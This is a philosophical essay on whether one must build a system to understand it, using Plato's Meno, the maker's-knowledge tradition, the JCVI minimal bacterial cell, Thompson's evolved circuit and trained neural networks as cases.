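# Understanding, building and having the answer: whether one must make a system to understand it, and what a solution leaves out

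## What it means to have a solution, to know it is right, and to understand it

A person can have the correct answer to a problem, and even know that it is correct, without understanding it. Philosophers have tried to say what such a person lacks since at least Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue of about 385 BCE (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). They still use two of its examples, a boy who solves a geometry problem and a man who has the right opinion about the road to the town of Larissa.

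The boy is a slave in Meno's household and has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks how long the side of a square with twice that area would be. The boy doubles the side, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. Under questioning he admits that he does not know, and Plato has Socrates count the admission as progress. Socrates then puts four of the two-foot squares together to make one large square and draws a diagonal across each, so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its small square into halves of two square feet. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is eight square feet, and its side is the diagonal of the original square.

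The boy has agreed to every step, and Meno grants that all the opinions were the boy's own, but Socrates still denies that the boy knows. The opinions "have just been stirred up in him, like a dream", and he would have "as exact an understanding of them as anyone" only if someone asked him the same questions repeatedly and in different forms. Socrates then argues that the soul is remembering what it learnt before birth, but the distinction between having the opinions and knowing doesn't depend on that doctrine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* article on the dialogue takes the lesson to illustrate states between complete knowledge and pure ignorance.

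In *Producing or reproducing reasoning?*, Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman found that many modern pupils stop where the boy did. They taught a forty-minute version of the lesson to 41 teenagers at a science camp in Patagonia. Of these, 32 (78%) answered its closing question correctly and would have passed an examination that ended where Plato's lesson ends. The researchers then gave these pupils a fresh square to double and asked them to show why their drawing was right, and only 57% could. On four further problems for which the diagonal is useful, such as drawing a square of half the area, the pupils who had doubled the fresh square got 63% right and those who had not got 17%, against 11% in a group that had no lesson. Scores on problems that do not need the diagonal differed much less (69%, 56% and 53%), so general skill at geometry probably does not account for the gap. The groups were small,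 each problem had a three-minute limit, and a few pupils who failed to double the fresh square solved related problems later in the test.

Plato has Socrates compare a man who knows the road to Larissa with one who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road it is. As long as his opinion is right, the second man is just as good a guide. Meno wonders why anyone should then prize knowledge more highly. Socrates replies that true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which ran away unless their owner tied them down. In the version on MIT OpenCourseWare's *Text Analysis Presentation*, opinions stay only when one ties them down with "an account of the reason why". A man who has only the right opinion cannot answer a stranger who insists that Larissa lies the other way, or find a detour if the bridge is down.

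What Plato calls knowledge (*episteme*) in this passage is closer to what most people would now call understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts that several scholars have argued for "understanding" as the better translation. Someone can know that it is raining just by looking, and know nothing else about rain, but *episteme* takes more work and involves seeing how one thing relates to another.

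These examples raise two questions. Must a person have built a system to understand it? What is missing when someone has a correct solution but does not follow the reasoning behind it? Here, a "solution" is any correct answer, proof, program or design, considered apart from the reasoning that led to it. A person has access to a solution if they can state, retrieve or use it, whether or not they understand it.

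The question about building concerns how a system was made and who took part. The question about solutions concerns what a person has once the output is available, whoever produced it. The Larissa example makes the two easy to confuse, since the man who knows the road has presumably also walked it. But someone who slept in a cart the whole way would have made the journey without being able to repeat it, and someone with a good map could explain every turn without leaving home.

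The question about building involves two separate claims. The necessity claim holds that one understands a system only if one has built it. The sufficiency claim holds that whoever has built a system thereby understands it. Either could be true while the other is false. Both draw on the old idea of maker's knowledge, the knowledge a person has of something because they brought it about. Even if we settled both claims, we would still need to explain what the boy fails to see in the theorem, because saying that he did not discover it himself does not explain this.

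### From familiarity to understanding a system

Everyday talk of "knowing" covers several states that need separate names. The tides provide an example of most of them.

People readily mistake *familiarity*, the feeling of being at home with a thing, for understanding. Someone who grew up beside a harbour may think they understand the tides because the rise and fall of the water is so familiar. Carl Hempel, a leading philosopher of science in the mid-twentieth century, was wary of tying explanation to understanding because a poor explanation can satisfy the questioner as much as a good one. Henk de Regt later replied that understanding is distinct from the feeling of it, and that a person may have either without the other.

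*Retrieval* is the ability to produce the answer on demand. A sailor can retrieve the time of tomorrow's high water by looking it up in a printed table or by learning the table by heart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but seems to understand very little.

A harbour master who has compared the table with the mark on the quay every day for ten years is better placed than the sailor, because she *knows that the answer is correct*. Establishing this is called checking, and she can do it without knowing what makes the water rise.

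Suppose a reliable source now tells her that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She *knows why* they occur, at least in the sense that she can name the cause. But Duncan Pritchard, who gives this example, expects her to keep asking questions, because she does not yet see how the cause produces the effect.

To *understand why*, she has to grasp the reasons well enough to explain the fact and to say how it would differ if the reasons were different. The moon pulls the water nearest to it harder than it pulls the centre of the earth, and it pulls the centre harder than it pulls the water on the far side. The oceans bulge on both sides as a result, and as the earth turns, most coasts have two high tides a day. This stretching force weakens with the cube of the moon's distance. Someone who grasps this can work out that a moon twice as far away would stretch the oceans one-eighth as strongly,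 and that with no moon there would still be smaller tides, because the sun stretches the oceans too.

The same gap exists outside science. Alison Hills points out that a person can accept, on someone else's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, and still have only a vague sense of how the second claim supports the first. Philosophers usually call what this person lacks "grasp", and they disagree about whether it is a special ability or simply more knowledge. Most agree that understanding requires the real reasons. In another of Pritchard's cases, a man blames an arsonist for a house fire that faulty wiring started. He does not understand why his house burned down, even if his explanation is coherent.

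*Understanding a system*, which philosophers call objectual understanding, involves more than grasping a single fact. A driver may understand that her car will not start this morning because the battery is flat. A mechanic who understands engines can also make sense of one he has never seen, and can anticipate which changes in one part will affect the others. Stephen Grimm describes what such a person has in mind as a map of dependences, in which each point stands for something that can vary and each arrow runs from a thing to whatever it affects. On his account, the mechanic must be able to imagine changing any one value and trace the consequences along the arrows, as well as accept that the arrows are there.

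These states run roughly from easier to harder, but people don't have to reach them in order. An oceanographer may understand the tides without having checked a tide table, and a mathematician may see the main reason for a result before anyone has verified the details.

### Opacity

A person may lack the reasons for an answer only because nobody has supplied them, or because the process that produced the answer has more steps than anyone could go through. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, introduced the term "epistemic opacity" with computer simulations in mind. A climate model, for example, calculates a figure for sea-level rise from its starting conditions in an enormous number of steps, most of which no scientist ever inspects. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) gives Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person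 does not then know every "epistemically relevant" element of it, meaning every step that matters for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes that knowledge impossible.

The definition is relative to a person and a time, so a process can be opaque to one person and clear to another, or opaque to someone today and clear to them next month. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque to defendants because its owner keeps it secret, though its documentation suggests that it is simple enough for a person to follow. Secrecy does not stop the owner from examining the program, whereas no one can follow a calculation with billions of steps.

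Beisbart's main objection concerns the word "relevant". If a simulation is divided into a few large stages, a scientist may well know them all, and then nothing is opaque. No one can know every step if it is divided into single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek avoid the problem by asking whether a person can survey every step of the justification. Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, measured by how hard it is for people to know and understand why the outcomes arise. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) criticizes accounts that follow Humphreys for usually tracing opacity to people's limitations, and argues that some of it has other sources.

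For most purposes, we can use a simpler definition in which a process is opaque to a person who does not or cannot follow its relevant steps. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a practical condition that the decision-maker or other responsible person must be able to follow the steps in good time. This matters for an overseer, who is charged with approving, stopping or correcting what a system does. An overseer who could reconstruct the steps in a year but has to decide by the afternoon is no better off than one who could never reconstruct them. In all these versions, opacity is a property of the process and not of its output, so the figure for sea-level rise is legible even though the process that produced it is opaque.

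### How a network is trained

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations in which adjustable numbers, called weights, set how strongly each intermediate result affects the next. Its makers choose how to arrange the calculations, which data to use, and a formula, the loss, that measures how far an output falls from the desired one. They usually start the weights at random values. A training program then runs examples through the network, computes the loss L, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight w would raise or lower L. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w, where the makers also choose the step size η. The program repeats this a very large number of times, and the largest networks have many billions of weights. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next piece of a text, and later rounds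 of training may score whole answers instead. The makers do not choose the final value of each weight or write the rules by which the finished network turns an input into an output. A system made this way is called a trained network, in contrast to a program whose instructions a programmer wrote.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, apply Humphreys's term to such networks because people cannot, in any reasonable time, follow the steps of training or the steps from a given input to its output. They report a distinction by Anders Søgaard that parallels the two questions above. Training-opacity concerns why the weights have their values, and so how the system came to be. Inference-opacity concerns why the network gives this output for that input, which is what a person holding the output would want to know. Opacity caused by complexity affects the makers as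 much as the users. It is debatable whether people who set up a training run have "built" the network in the sense that the necessity and sufficiency claims need. Doboszewski and Elder also hold that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable without looking inside it if independent methods are available to check its results, which would put the astronomers in the same position as the harbour master.

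Two education researchers, Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides, gave Plato's problem of doubling a square to ChatGPT-4, a chatbot since replaced by newer models. According to the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly*, it could describe Socrates' construction when they asked about Plato, but when they asked it to double a square it used algebra. It produced the diagonal only after they complained that its answer was neither elegant nor exact. They then asked for a rectangle of twice the area and the same proportions. ChatGPT-4 answered that there was no geometrical solution, because the diagonal of a rectangle does not give one. It was right about the diagonal, but a geometrical solution does exist. If squares are drawn on two adjacent sides of the rectangle, their diagonals give the side lengths of the larger one, so Socrates' construction used twice solves the problem.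 Marco thought it very unlikely that the false claim came from the training text, and suspected that ChatGPT-4 had improvised it. But he and Stylianides had only the conversation to go on, and they warned against reading much into it.

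## The claim that we understand only what we make

Medieval theologians held that God knows the world completely because he made it. *La tradición del conocimiento del hacedor y su relación con el escepticismo* (Alarcón, 2023), following the historian Amos Funkenstein, describes how seventeenth-century writers on science and politics began to claim that human beings, too, know things by making them. These writers took geometry as their model, because in geometry people construct the objects they reason about.

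Plato thought that the people who use a thing understand it better than the people who make it. In his *Cratylus* the weaver knows the shuttle better than the carpenter who made it, and in the *Republic* the horseman knows more about reins and bits than the cobbler and the smith do. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *A Defence of Constructionism*, finds this absurd and offers the counterexample of a driver whose car has broken down. He adds that in the *Euthydemus* Plato briefly asks for a knowledge that combines making a thing with using it, but separates harp-makers from harp-players again a few lines later. Plato's examples do support the weaker point that someone may understand how a thing fits together without understanding what makes it good for its purpose. A rider can tell whether a bit suits the horse, but a smith who has never ridden may not be able to.

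### From Bacon to Feynman's blackboard

Francis Bacon, the English lawyer and philosopher, repeated in his *Novum Organum* (1620) the old maxim that to know truly is to know through causes. Floridi takes him to mean that we can know only what we make ourselves. The historian of science Maurizio Esposito reads Bacon more modestly in *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* (2025), the fullest recent account of this idea. In his account, Bacon's investigator proposes hypotheses and uses experiments to rule some of them out, so making is a means to knowledge rather than knowledge itself.

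Thomas Hobbes was more explicit in a passage of 1656 that Floridi quotes. Hobbes wrote that a subject is demonstrable when the person who studies it also constructs its objects, because he then only has to deduce the consequences of his own operation. Geometry qualifies because we draw the lines and figures ourselves, and political philosophy qualifies "because we make the commonwealth ourselves". The study of natural bodies does not qualify, since we do not know their construction and have to infer it from the effects.

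Giambattista Vico, a Neapolitan philosopher, turned this into a general principle in 1710, in *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians*. He held that the true (*verum*) and the made (*factum*) are convertible, meaning that each can stand in for the other. Vico argued that Descartes, who had looked for certainty in clear and distinct ideas, had confused awareness with knowledge. In Esposito's illustration, even a sceptic with toothache does not doubt that he has it, but he may well doubt any account of its cause. For Vico, knowing a thing requires possessing its causes, and people possess them when they produce the thing. He therefore thought that we know mathematics well and that only God fully knows nature. In his view, an experiment gives us a partial grasp of nature because it repeats God's work on an infinitely smaller scale.

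In his later *New Science*, Vico applied the principle to laws, languages, myths and institutions, because humans made those too. But he also wrote, in a passage Alarcón quotes, that God creates things by knowing them, whereas the first peoples made their world in "robust ignorance" and by force of imagination. The founders of marriage or property did not understand what they were founding, but a scholar who reconstructs their thinking many centuries later does. The makers and the knower are then different people, and the principle covers both only by calling them "we". Hobbes's argument has the same problem, because most subjects of a commonwealth had no part in setting it up.

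The principle can also lead to scepticism about science, because if we know only what we make, and we did not make nature, then we do not know nature. The Brazilian philosopher Danilo Marcondes, whose reading Alarcón examines, treats maker's knowledge as a sceptical argument for this reason. Immanuel Kant kept the principle without giving up scientific knowledge. In the 1787 preface to his *Critique of Pure Reason*, he wrote that reason has insight only into what it produces according to its own plan, and one of his examples was Galileo rolling balls of a chosen weight down a slope. Galileo devised the question and supplied the concepts that let him recognise an answer, although he did not make the balls fall as they do.

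When the physicist Richard Feynman died in 1988, his blackboard at Caltech had the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" on it. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome containing several coded messages. Esposito gives one of them as "What I cannot build, I cannot understand," which misquotes Feynman in two places. It replaces "create" with "build," which suggests putting parts together, whereas a physicist can create a proof or a derivation. It also replaces "do not understand," which describes Feynman's understanding at the time, with "cannot understand," which means that understanding is impossible.

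In both versions, someone who cannot make a thing does not understand it. Equivalently, if Feynman understands a thing, he can create it. This requires him to be able to create what he understands, but not to have already created it. It also doesn't follow that whoever has created something understands it. Feynman also wrote on the same blackboard that one should know how to solve every problem that has been solved, so by "create" he probably meant working a result out for oneself.

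### Necessary, though perhaps not sufficient

Esposito concludes that making is "the necessary, although perhaps not the sufficient, condition for comprehending anything". This sounds like the necessity claim, but he uses "making" broadly, to cover every human practice and product, including language and law, and the maker is usually a community working over generations. In *Giambattista Vico and the philosophical counter-canons*, a short summary of the book, Esposito (2025) extends this to numbers and lines, which he traces back to collective human activity. He also grants that writers have used the word in so many ways that no single concept runs through the tradition. On his view, people had to work on the world before they could theorise about it. That may be true, but a person who has never built a clock could satisfy the condition just by growing up among people who make things, so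 it does not tell us whether she has to build a clock to understand one.

His appendix answers two challenges to Vico from the 1980s. The American historian Perez Zagorin denied that the principle gives history any advantage over natural science. Historians cannot prove their results from definitions, as geometers can, and the language they work with is more ambiguous than that of any demonstrative science. If anything, he thought, natural science had the advantage. Historical knowledge may be sound, but it has to rest on something other than our having made history.

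Esposito replies that Vico used "history" in a different sense from professional historians. Vico wanted an account of how the human mind and its institutions develop, and he relied on imagination to enter the minds of early peoples. Unless those peoples were makers like us, such imagining would be mere invention. This is a good defence of the principle's place in Vico's book. But Esposito readily grants that the principle can't ground the historical and social sciences, which is the part of Zagorin's challenge that matters outside Vico scholarship.

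Stephen Gaukroger, a British philosopher, objected that Vico did just what he criticised Descartes for doing, which was to treat scepticism as one general problem and offer one general answer to it. Descartes's answer was "I think, therefore I am", and Vico's was that we know what we make. According to Esposito, refuting the sceptic was only a secondary use of the principle. Vico mainly wanted to win respect for kinds of knowledge that Descartes had dismissed as merely probable, and by certainty he meant the practical kind people have as participants in a world they helped to make. Esposito recommends treating the principle as a set of maxims, and warns that anyone who uses it as a foundation will probably be disappointed. A maxim can guide research without being true in every case, so this reply keeps the principle but gives up the strict "only" in "we know only what we make".

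### Three arguments for the maker

If the principle is not a foundation, it needs arguments to support it. The tradition contains at least three, which writers often fail to distinguish.

The argument from the plan is the one that fits God best:

1. A maker who works on purpose has a plan of the thing.
2. The thing works as it does because it follows the plan.
3. Whoever grasps a plan that the thing follows understands how the thing works.
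4. So the maker understands how the thing works.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. The premise is trivially true of an all-powerful creator, and close to true in geometry, where a circle has no properties except those that follow from its definition. But a geometer who has the definition must still work out its consequences, and can get them wrong, as Hobbes did when he tried to square the circle. His passage about demonstration comes from the dedication of a book in which he defended his geometry, including that attempt, against the Oxford mathematician John Wallis.

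The premise can fail outright for physical things. The engineers of London's Millennium Bridge had drawings of every part, but when the bridge opened in June 2000 it swayed sideways under the crowd, and it closed two days later. Their plan did not allow for the way people adjust their steps on a moving deck. The argument also supports only the sufficiency claim. To support the necessity claim, it would need the further premise that only the maker can have the plan, which is false, because anyone who can read the drawings can have it too. Engineers can even recover a plan by taking apart a rival's machine.

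The bridge's engineers found out what was wrong by sending groups of people across it and measuring the movement. This is the kind of learning that the argument from intervention describes:

1. To understand a system, one must know what would change if some part of it changed.
2. Watching alone often cannot show this, because two things may vary together without either causing the other. Changing one part and leaving the rest alone can show it.
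3. A builder changes parts and sees what happens.
4. So a builder comes to understand the system.

This argument depends mainly on premise 2, which applies to any intervention, including those in systems the person didn't make. A mechanic who swaps a battery and a biologist who disables a gene both intervene in this way. Premise 3 connects the argument to builders, but it is true only of builders who try things out. Someone who follows the instructions once without a mistake sees one arrangement and one result, and may well learn less than a clumsy builder who has to find out why the thing doesn't work. The necessity claim would also require intervention to be the *only* way to learn what depends on what. But we know how the tides depend on the moon's distance from the earth without ever having moved the moon, because that distance varies every month and we can use the theory of gravity to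 work out what a larger change would do.

The argument from the test is Feynman's:

1. Whoever understands a system can produce something that works in the same way.
2. This person cannot.
3. So this person does not understand the system.

The argument depends on what "produce" means in premise 1. Astrophysicists can understand stars but cannot make one, because they lack the material. The premise is far more plausible if a derivation or a working model counts as producing something. Floridi defends a version like this. He holds that people know something when they can build it, which includes reproducing, simulating or modelling it, and can also fit the result into the network of relations that accounts for it. He says that people know a theorem if they can prove it, not if they can merely state it. Goldin and colleagues gave their pupils this kind of test when they set them a new square.

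The test is whether a person could build the system now, so someone who has never built it may pass, and someone who built it years ago from a manual may fail. Failing shows a lack of understanding, but passing may show only a good memory. Floridi's added condition about the network of relations would be pointless if being able to build the system were enough.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

In *What a maker's knowledge could be*, Floridi (2016) uses a thought experiment to examine what a maker has that other people lack. Alice is playing chess with Bob and moves her king's pawn forward two squares. Bob sees the move and tells Carol, who is in another room. Here, Floridi counts people as knowing about the move if they hold true information that it happened and can give the right account of it, such as a justification or an explanation.

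Alice, Bob and Carol all hold the same true information about the move. If someone announces it to them, Carol may learn something, but Alice and Bob will find the announcement redundant, and their reactions wouldn't reveal which of them had moved the pawn. Any difference in their knowledge must therefore lie in the accounts they can give. Carol has no account, because Floridi stipulates that she can't appeal to Bob's reliability, so strictly speaking she is informed of the move without knowing it. Bob can say that he saw the move, while Alice can say that she made it and what strategy she had in mind.

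The pawn would be where it is even if Bob had hallucinated a different move. Alice's action, however, makes the statement true and is also her reason for believing it. She would normally see herself make the move too, so Floridi has her play by correspondence, which lets her know where the pawn stands on Bob's board without seeing the board. Similarly, someone who has just put two spoons of sugar in a cup of coffee can know it is sweet without tasting it. Floridi calls this knowledge *ab anteriori*. It isn't *a priori* in the usual sense, because Alice could not have worked out by reasoning alone that the pawn had moved, and it doesn't come from observing the result either. Alice works from a blueprint and changes the board to fit it, whereas Bob has a model that he adjusts to fit the board.

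Floridi assumes throughout that Alice succeeds. That is reasonable for describing what kind of knowledge she has when she has it, but it leaves out how she could know that she has succeeded. Suppose someone has filled the sugar bowl with salt. Alice is now confident and wrong, and Bob would learn more from one sip than she does from her plan. Makers usually have to check the result to know whether they have succeeded, just as anyone else would.

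Even when Alice does succeed, she knows only that the pawn has moved and why she moved it. A beginner who has learnt to open every game this way has the same *ab anteriori* knowledge as a grandmaster, but may not see that the move opens lines for the queen and bishop. If Bob is a stronger player than Alice, he understands the position better although he did not create it. Likewise, people don't learn how sugar dissolves by sweetening coffee. Floridi concludes that the maker knows a system from within, and he applies the idea to someone building an Ikea table. But the chess case shows only that people who cause a change have a special account of that change, which explains how they know that it was made and for what purpose. An account of how the system works would have to come from the content of the blueprint, which can be as little as "pawn forward two squares" or as much as a complete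 theory of the opening.

### What counts as building

"Build" can mean at least five things, and each gives a different pair of claims.

| To build is to | Necessity claim: one understands a system only if one | Sufficiency claim: one understands a system if one |
|---|---|---|
| cause | brought it about | brought it about |
| assemble | put it together from a recipe | put it together from a recipe |
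| design | devised its plan | devised its plan |
| reproduce | can make another that behaves the same way | can make another that behaves the same way |
| simulate | can make a model that behaves as it does | can make a model that behaves as it does |

In the last two rows, the wording changes from what a person has done to what the person can do. Defenders of the necessity claim often make the same change without saying so, because being able to make a system is much easier to defend as a requirement for understanding it than having made it.

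Causing a thing is the weakest sense of making it, and both claims fail in that sense. Parents cause their children, and Vico's first peoples caused institutions they did not understand. The claims do little better if making means assembling, since someone can solder a radio kit together from the leaflet and hear it play without knowing what a capacitor does.

The claim that making something is sufficient for understanding it is strongest for design, since a designer has to decide what each part is for, but it holds only as far as the thing behaves according to plan. People who train a neural network cause it to exist, but they design only the training procedure, not the weights. The argument therefore shows that they understand the training, but not that they understand the resulting network.

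A locksmith can reproduce a key without knowing which lock it opens. Researchers at the Venter Institute chemically synthesised a bacterium's genome and placed their motto about building in it, but they had copied most of the sequence from a natural species. They later cut that genome down to make a minimal cell, which lived and divided although they did not know what many of its genes did.

The necessity claim is most plausible for simulation, if a model in the head or on paper counts. But Grimm means something close to the ability to run such a model when he talks about understanding a system, so the claim is nearly true by definition. A person can also meet it without building anything in the ordinary sense. The sufficiency claim still fails, because a model can give the right output for reasons unrelated to how the system works. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, built a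 machine of wheels and pulleys that predicted the tides by adding together waves of different periods. Its operators set the size of each wave from a harbour's past records and could print next year's table without knowing why that harbour had those tides.

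## Building something without understanding it

If someone has built a working system and still doesn't understand how it works, then building a system is not sufficient for understanding it. The people who made a minimal bacterium, an unusual electronic circuit and today's neural networks all seem to have built something they didn't understand. They knew their materials well, so we need to look closely at what they lacked.

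### The minimal cell

The researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) started with the synthetic genome that carried their motto, a near-copy of the genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides*, and set out to remove every gene the cell could do without in the laboratory. They hoped to make a cell so simple that they could find out what each remaining gene does.

*Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, 2016) describes a first design based on published biochemistry and on a survey in which the team disrupted genes at random and noted which disruptions the cells survived. The design left out 440 genes that seemed unnecessary. The team built it in eight segments and tested each one in a cell that kept the other seven-eighths of the old genome. Only one of the eight gave living colonies, and those grew poorly. The team concluded that they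 had lacked "sufficient knowledge to design a functional minimal genome from first principles".

The team's survey was misleading because a gene counted as unnecessary if cells could form a colony without it. When the team repeated the survey and let the cells multiply for more than 40 generations, the slow growers died out. This revealed 229 "quasi-essential" genes, which a cell can live without but needs to grow well. Four of them code for a transporter that carries building blocks of DNA and RNA into the cell. The team had deleted all four from the first design, partly because earlier records listed them as genes for a sugar transporter.

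In the next design, all eight segments worked when tested separately, but a genome made of all eight did not produce a living cell. The main problem was redundancy. If two genes do the same essential job, the cell survives the loss of either one, so both seem unnecessary in the survey. The team had removed one gene of such a pair from one segment and its partner from another. They identified 26 genes that might need to be put back, and after two more rounds of design they had a living cell, JCVI-syn3.0. It has 473 genes, about half the original number, and takes three hours to double instead of one. The first design had left out 111 of those 473 genes.

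The builders could write out the whole genome, but they didn't know what 149 of its genes were for. They could name the general type of protein for 84, such as an enzyme that acts on some unidentified substance, but had no idea what the other 65 did. Some years later John Glass, one of the team, told BioWorld that the number of unknown genes had fallen to between 85 and 100. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) give the latest count in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, where they say that biologists still don't know what about 15% of the protein-coding genes do. They examined 56 proteins that had no informative description and found that 16 resemble known ones.

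Comparing the 56 with the earlier 149 overstates the progress, because the 149 included genes whose general type was known and the 56 do not. It is fairer to compare the 56 with the original 65. The 16 new matches are also computer predictions that still need to be tested by experiment. Several of the proteins look like broken copies of enzymes, and others resemble bacterial toxins, which is odd in a cell that needs nearly all its genes and lives in a rich broth free of parasites.

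According to *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?*, about 34% of the genes of *Escherichia coli* K12, a natural bacterium, lack experimental evidence of their function. In 2016, the share of genes without a specific known function in the synthetic cell syn3.0 was 31%. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different standards and biologists have studied *E. coli* far more, but the makers of syn3.0 clearly did not come to understand most of what had puzzled them about natural cells by building one.

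Building the cell did teach them which genes it cannot lose. On Grimm's map of dependences, each of these genes has an arrow straight to the cell's survival, with none of the steps in between. Even these arrows can be misleading. Mushegian and colleagues point out that disrupting a gene sometimes harms the cell by disturbing neighbouring genes, so the cell may not need the disrupted gene's own protein. Which genes are indispensable also depends on which have already been removed, as the redundant pairs showed.

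The deletions also surprised the builders. Syn3.0 grew into long filaments and large bubbles, and the team later restored normal division by putting back seven genes, five of which had completely unknown roles. Elizabeth Strychalski, who helped lead that work, said in a JCVI announcement that biologists' ability to write genomes had outpaced their ability to predict what a genome will do. The original team had a rule for preserving promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. But Enguang Fu and colleagues report, in an abstract for JCVI's *Minimal Cell Workshop* of October 2026, that the deletions still removed some promoters and so changed the activity of several genes the team had kept.

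Researchers can now also build the cell on a computer. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the complete life cycle of a close relative of syn3.0. Their model relies partly on an artificial force to push the two copies of the chromosome apart, because nobody knows how the real cell separates them.

### The evolved circuit

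The JCVI team at least decided which genes to keep. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, left the equivalent decisions to a computer program. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes his experiment with a reconfigurable chip, which is made of small cells whose functions and connections a user can set. He used 100 of these cells, and a string of 1,800 bits determined all their settings.

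The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady five volts for one and zero for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within about five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people thought it could not be done.

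The program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then copied the best string into the next generation and made 49 new ones by recombining and mutating the others, favoring high scorers. None of the original 50 could do the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did it without visible error. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on a different project.

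He then had to investigate his own circuit. He looked for cells whose output he could hold constant without harming performance, and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the circuit's output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

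The circuit also depended on the physical state of the chip. It worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the run, but made mistakes when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the same settings onto another part of the chip, the score dropped by about 7%, and the program needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance.

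Thompson had the complete wiring diagram and knew exactly how he had obtained it, but he couldn't explain how the 32 cells told the tones apart. His discussion suggests that the circuit was hard to understand because he hadn't limited how its parts could affect one another. He didn't need to, because his program only had to measure the result. A person designing such a circuit on paper would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Human designers avoid this by dividing a system into parts they can understand separately and limiting how those parts affect one another, which also makes the finished system easier to understand.

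He did learn from building it that earlier runs had failed because their scoring recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements. But this is knowledge about how to breed circuits. He learnt most of what he knew about this particular circuit by testing it once it was finished, and someone else could have done those tests.

### Trained networks

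People who train a neural network are in much the same position as Thompson, because a program finds the weights. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, discusses Paul Humphreys's view that people build the hardware, software and architecture, but "the details of the internal representations are constructed by the computer, not by humans".

Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. When researchers prepare brain images by hand, a psychiatrist helps them choose what to measure, such as the thickness of the cortex, and can explain why it is relevant. A network can instead derive its own features from the pixels, but it is hard to tell how it arrived at them or whether they are relevant to psychiatry.

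The makers of a neural network may be wrong about what it has learnt, even when it performs well. A network can accurately sort medical images into "cancer" and "non-cancer" by relying on non-medical information that someone accidentally left in the images. Researchers call this a shortcut, and a network that uses one may fail on images from a hospital that doesn't leave the same traces. The makers know the training objective and the network's score, but they can't tell from these whether it is using the tumour to classify the images.

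### Selection by results

In all these cases, a test of results replaced the plan used in ordinary design, which sets out how a thing is to work. Many different mechanisms may pass the same test, because it specifies only what the thing has to do. During Thompson's run, for example, the best circuit changed from giving the high voltage for the slow tone to giving it for the fast one, and his scoring treated the two as equally good.

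The argument from the plan assumed that a thing works as it does because it follows its maker's plan. When selection by results determines the details instead, they are there because versions with them scored well. The maker can know the test and the selection procedure completely and still not know how the winning version works, because no one planned its inner workings.

The minimal cell fits this pattern less well than the others, because the team had a reason for each deletion. But they kept many of the genes only because cells without them died or grew badly. The genes themselves came from natural evolution, which is also unplanned.

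The argument from intervention also has a limit here. All these methods involve changing parts and seeing what happens, but a person learns from a change only by paying attention to the outcome. Thompson's program carried out about 250,000 trials, and nobody asked why a particular mutation had helped. The JCVI team went through only four rounds of design, but they investigated their failures and so discovered the redundant pairs. They probably learnt more per trial because they could not leave the work to a program.

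### Did they build the product or only the process?

A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that Thompson built a breeding program, which he understood, and that the program built the circuit. Similarly, people who train networks build a training procedure, which produces the weights. If so, they all understood what they built. Ratti gives this reply some support by arguing, against Humphreys, that scientists can keep meaningful control over important components of machine learning that Humphreys neglects, and that such control comes in degrees.

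Whether the reply works depends on what the defender counts as built. If people count as having built only the parts of a thing that they understand, the sufficiency claim is true by definition and therefore uninformative. The defender needs a test that doesn't mention understanding. A reasonable one is whether people decided the details of the thing. By this test, Thompson did not build the circuit and the makers of a network did not build its weights, so neither is a counterexample.

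The minimal cell is still a problem for the defender, because the JCVI team chose the genes in its genome and had the DNA made to order. They often kept a gene without knowing what the cell needed it for, so they did not fully understand even their selection of genes. It therefore doesn't help the defender to say that they built only the selection and not the genes themselves.

The team also developed genome transplantation, which puts a whole genome into a cell of another species so that the new genome takes control of the cell. In another abstract for the JCVI workshop, Léa Wagner and colleagues write that its molecular mechanisms remain poorly understood, especially how the host cell starts to read the new genome. The defender could answer that the host cell does that part and that the team did not build the host. But if the defender treats every gap in the makers' understanding as proof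 that something else did the building, the claim is once again true by definition.

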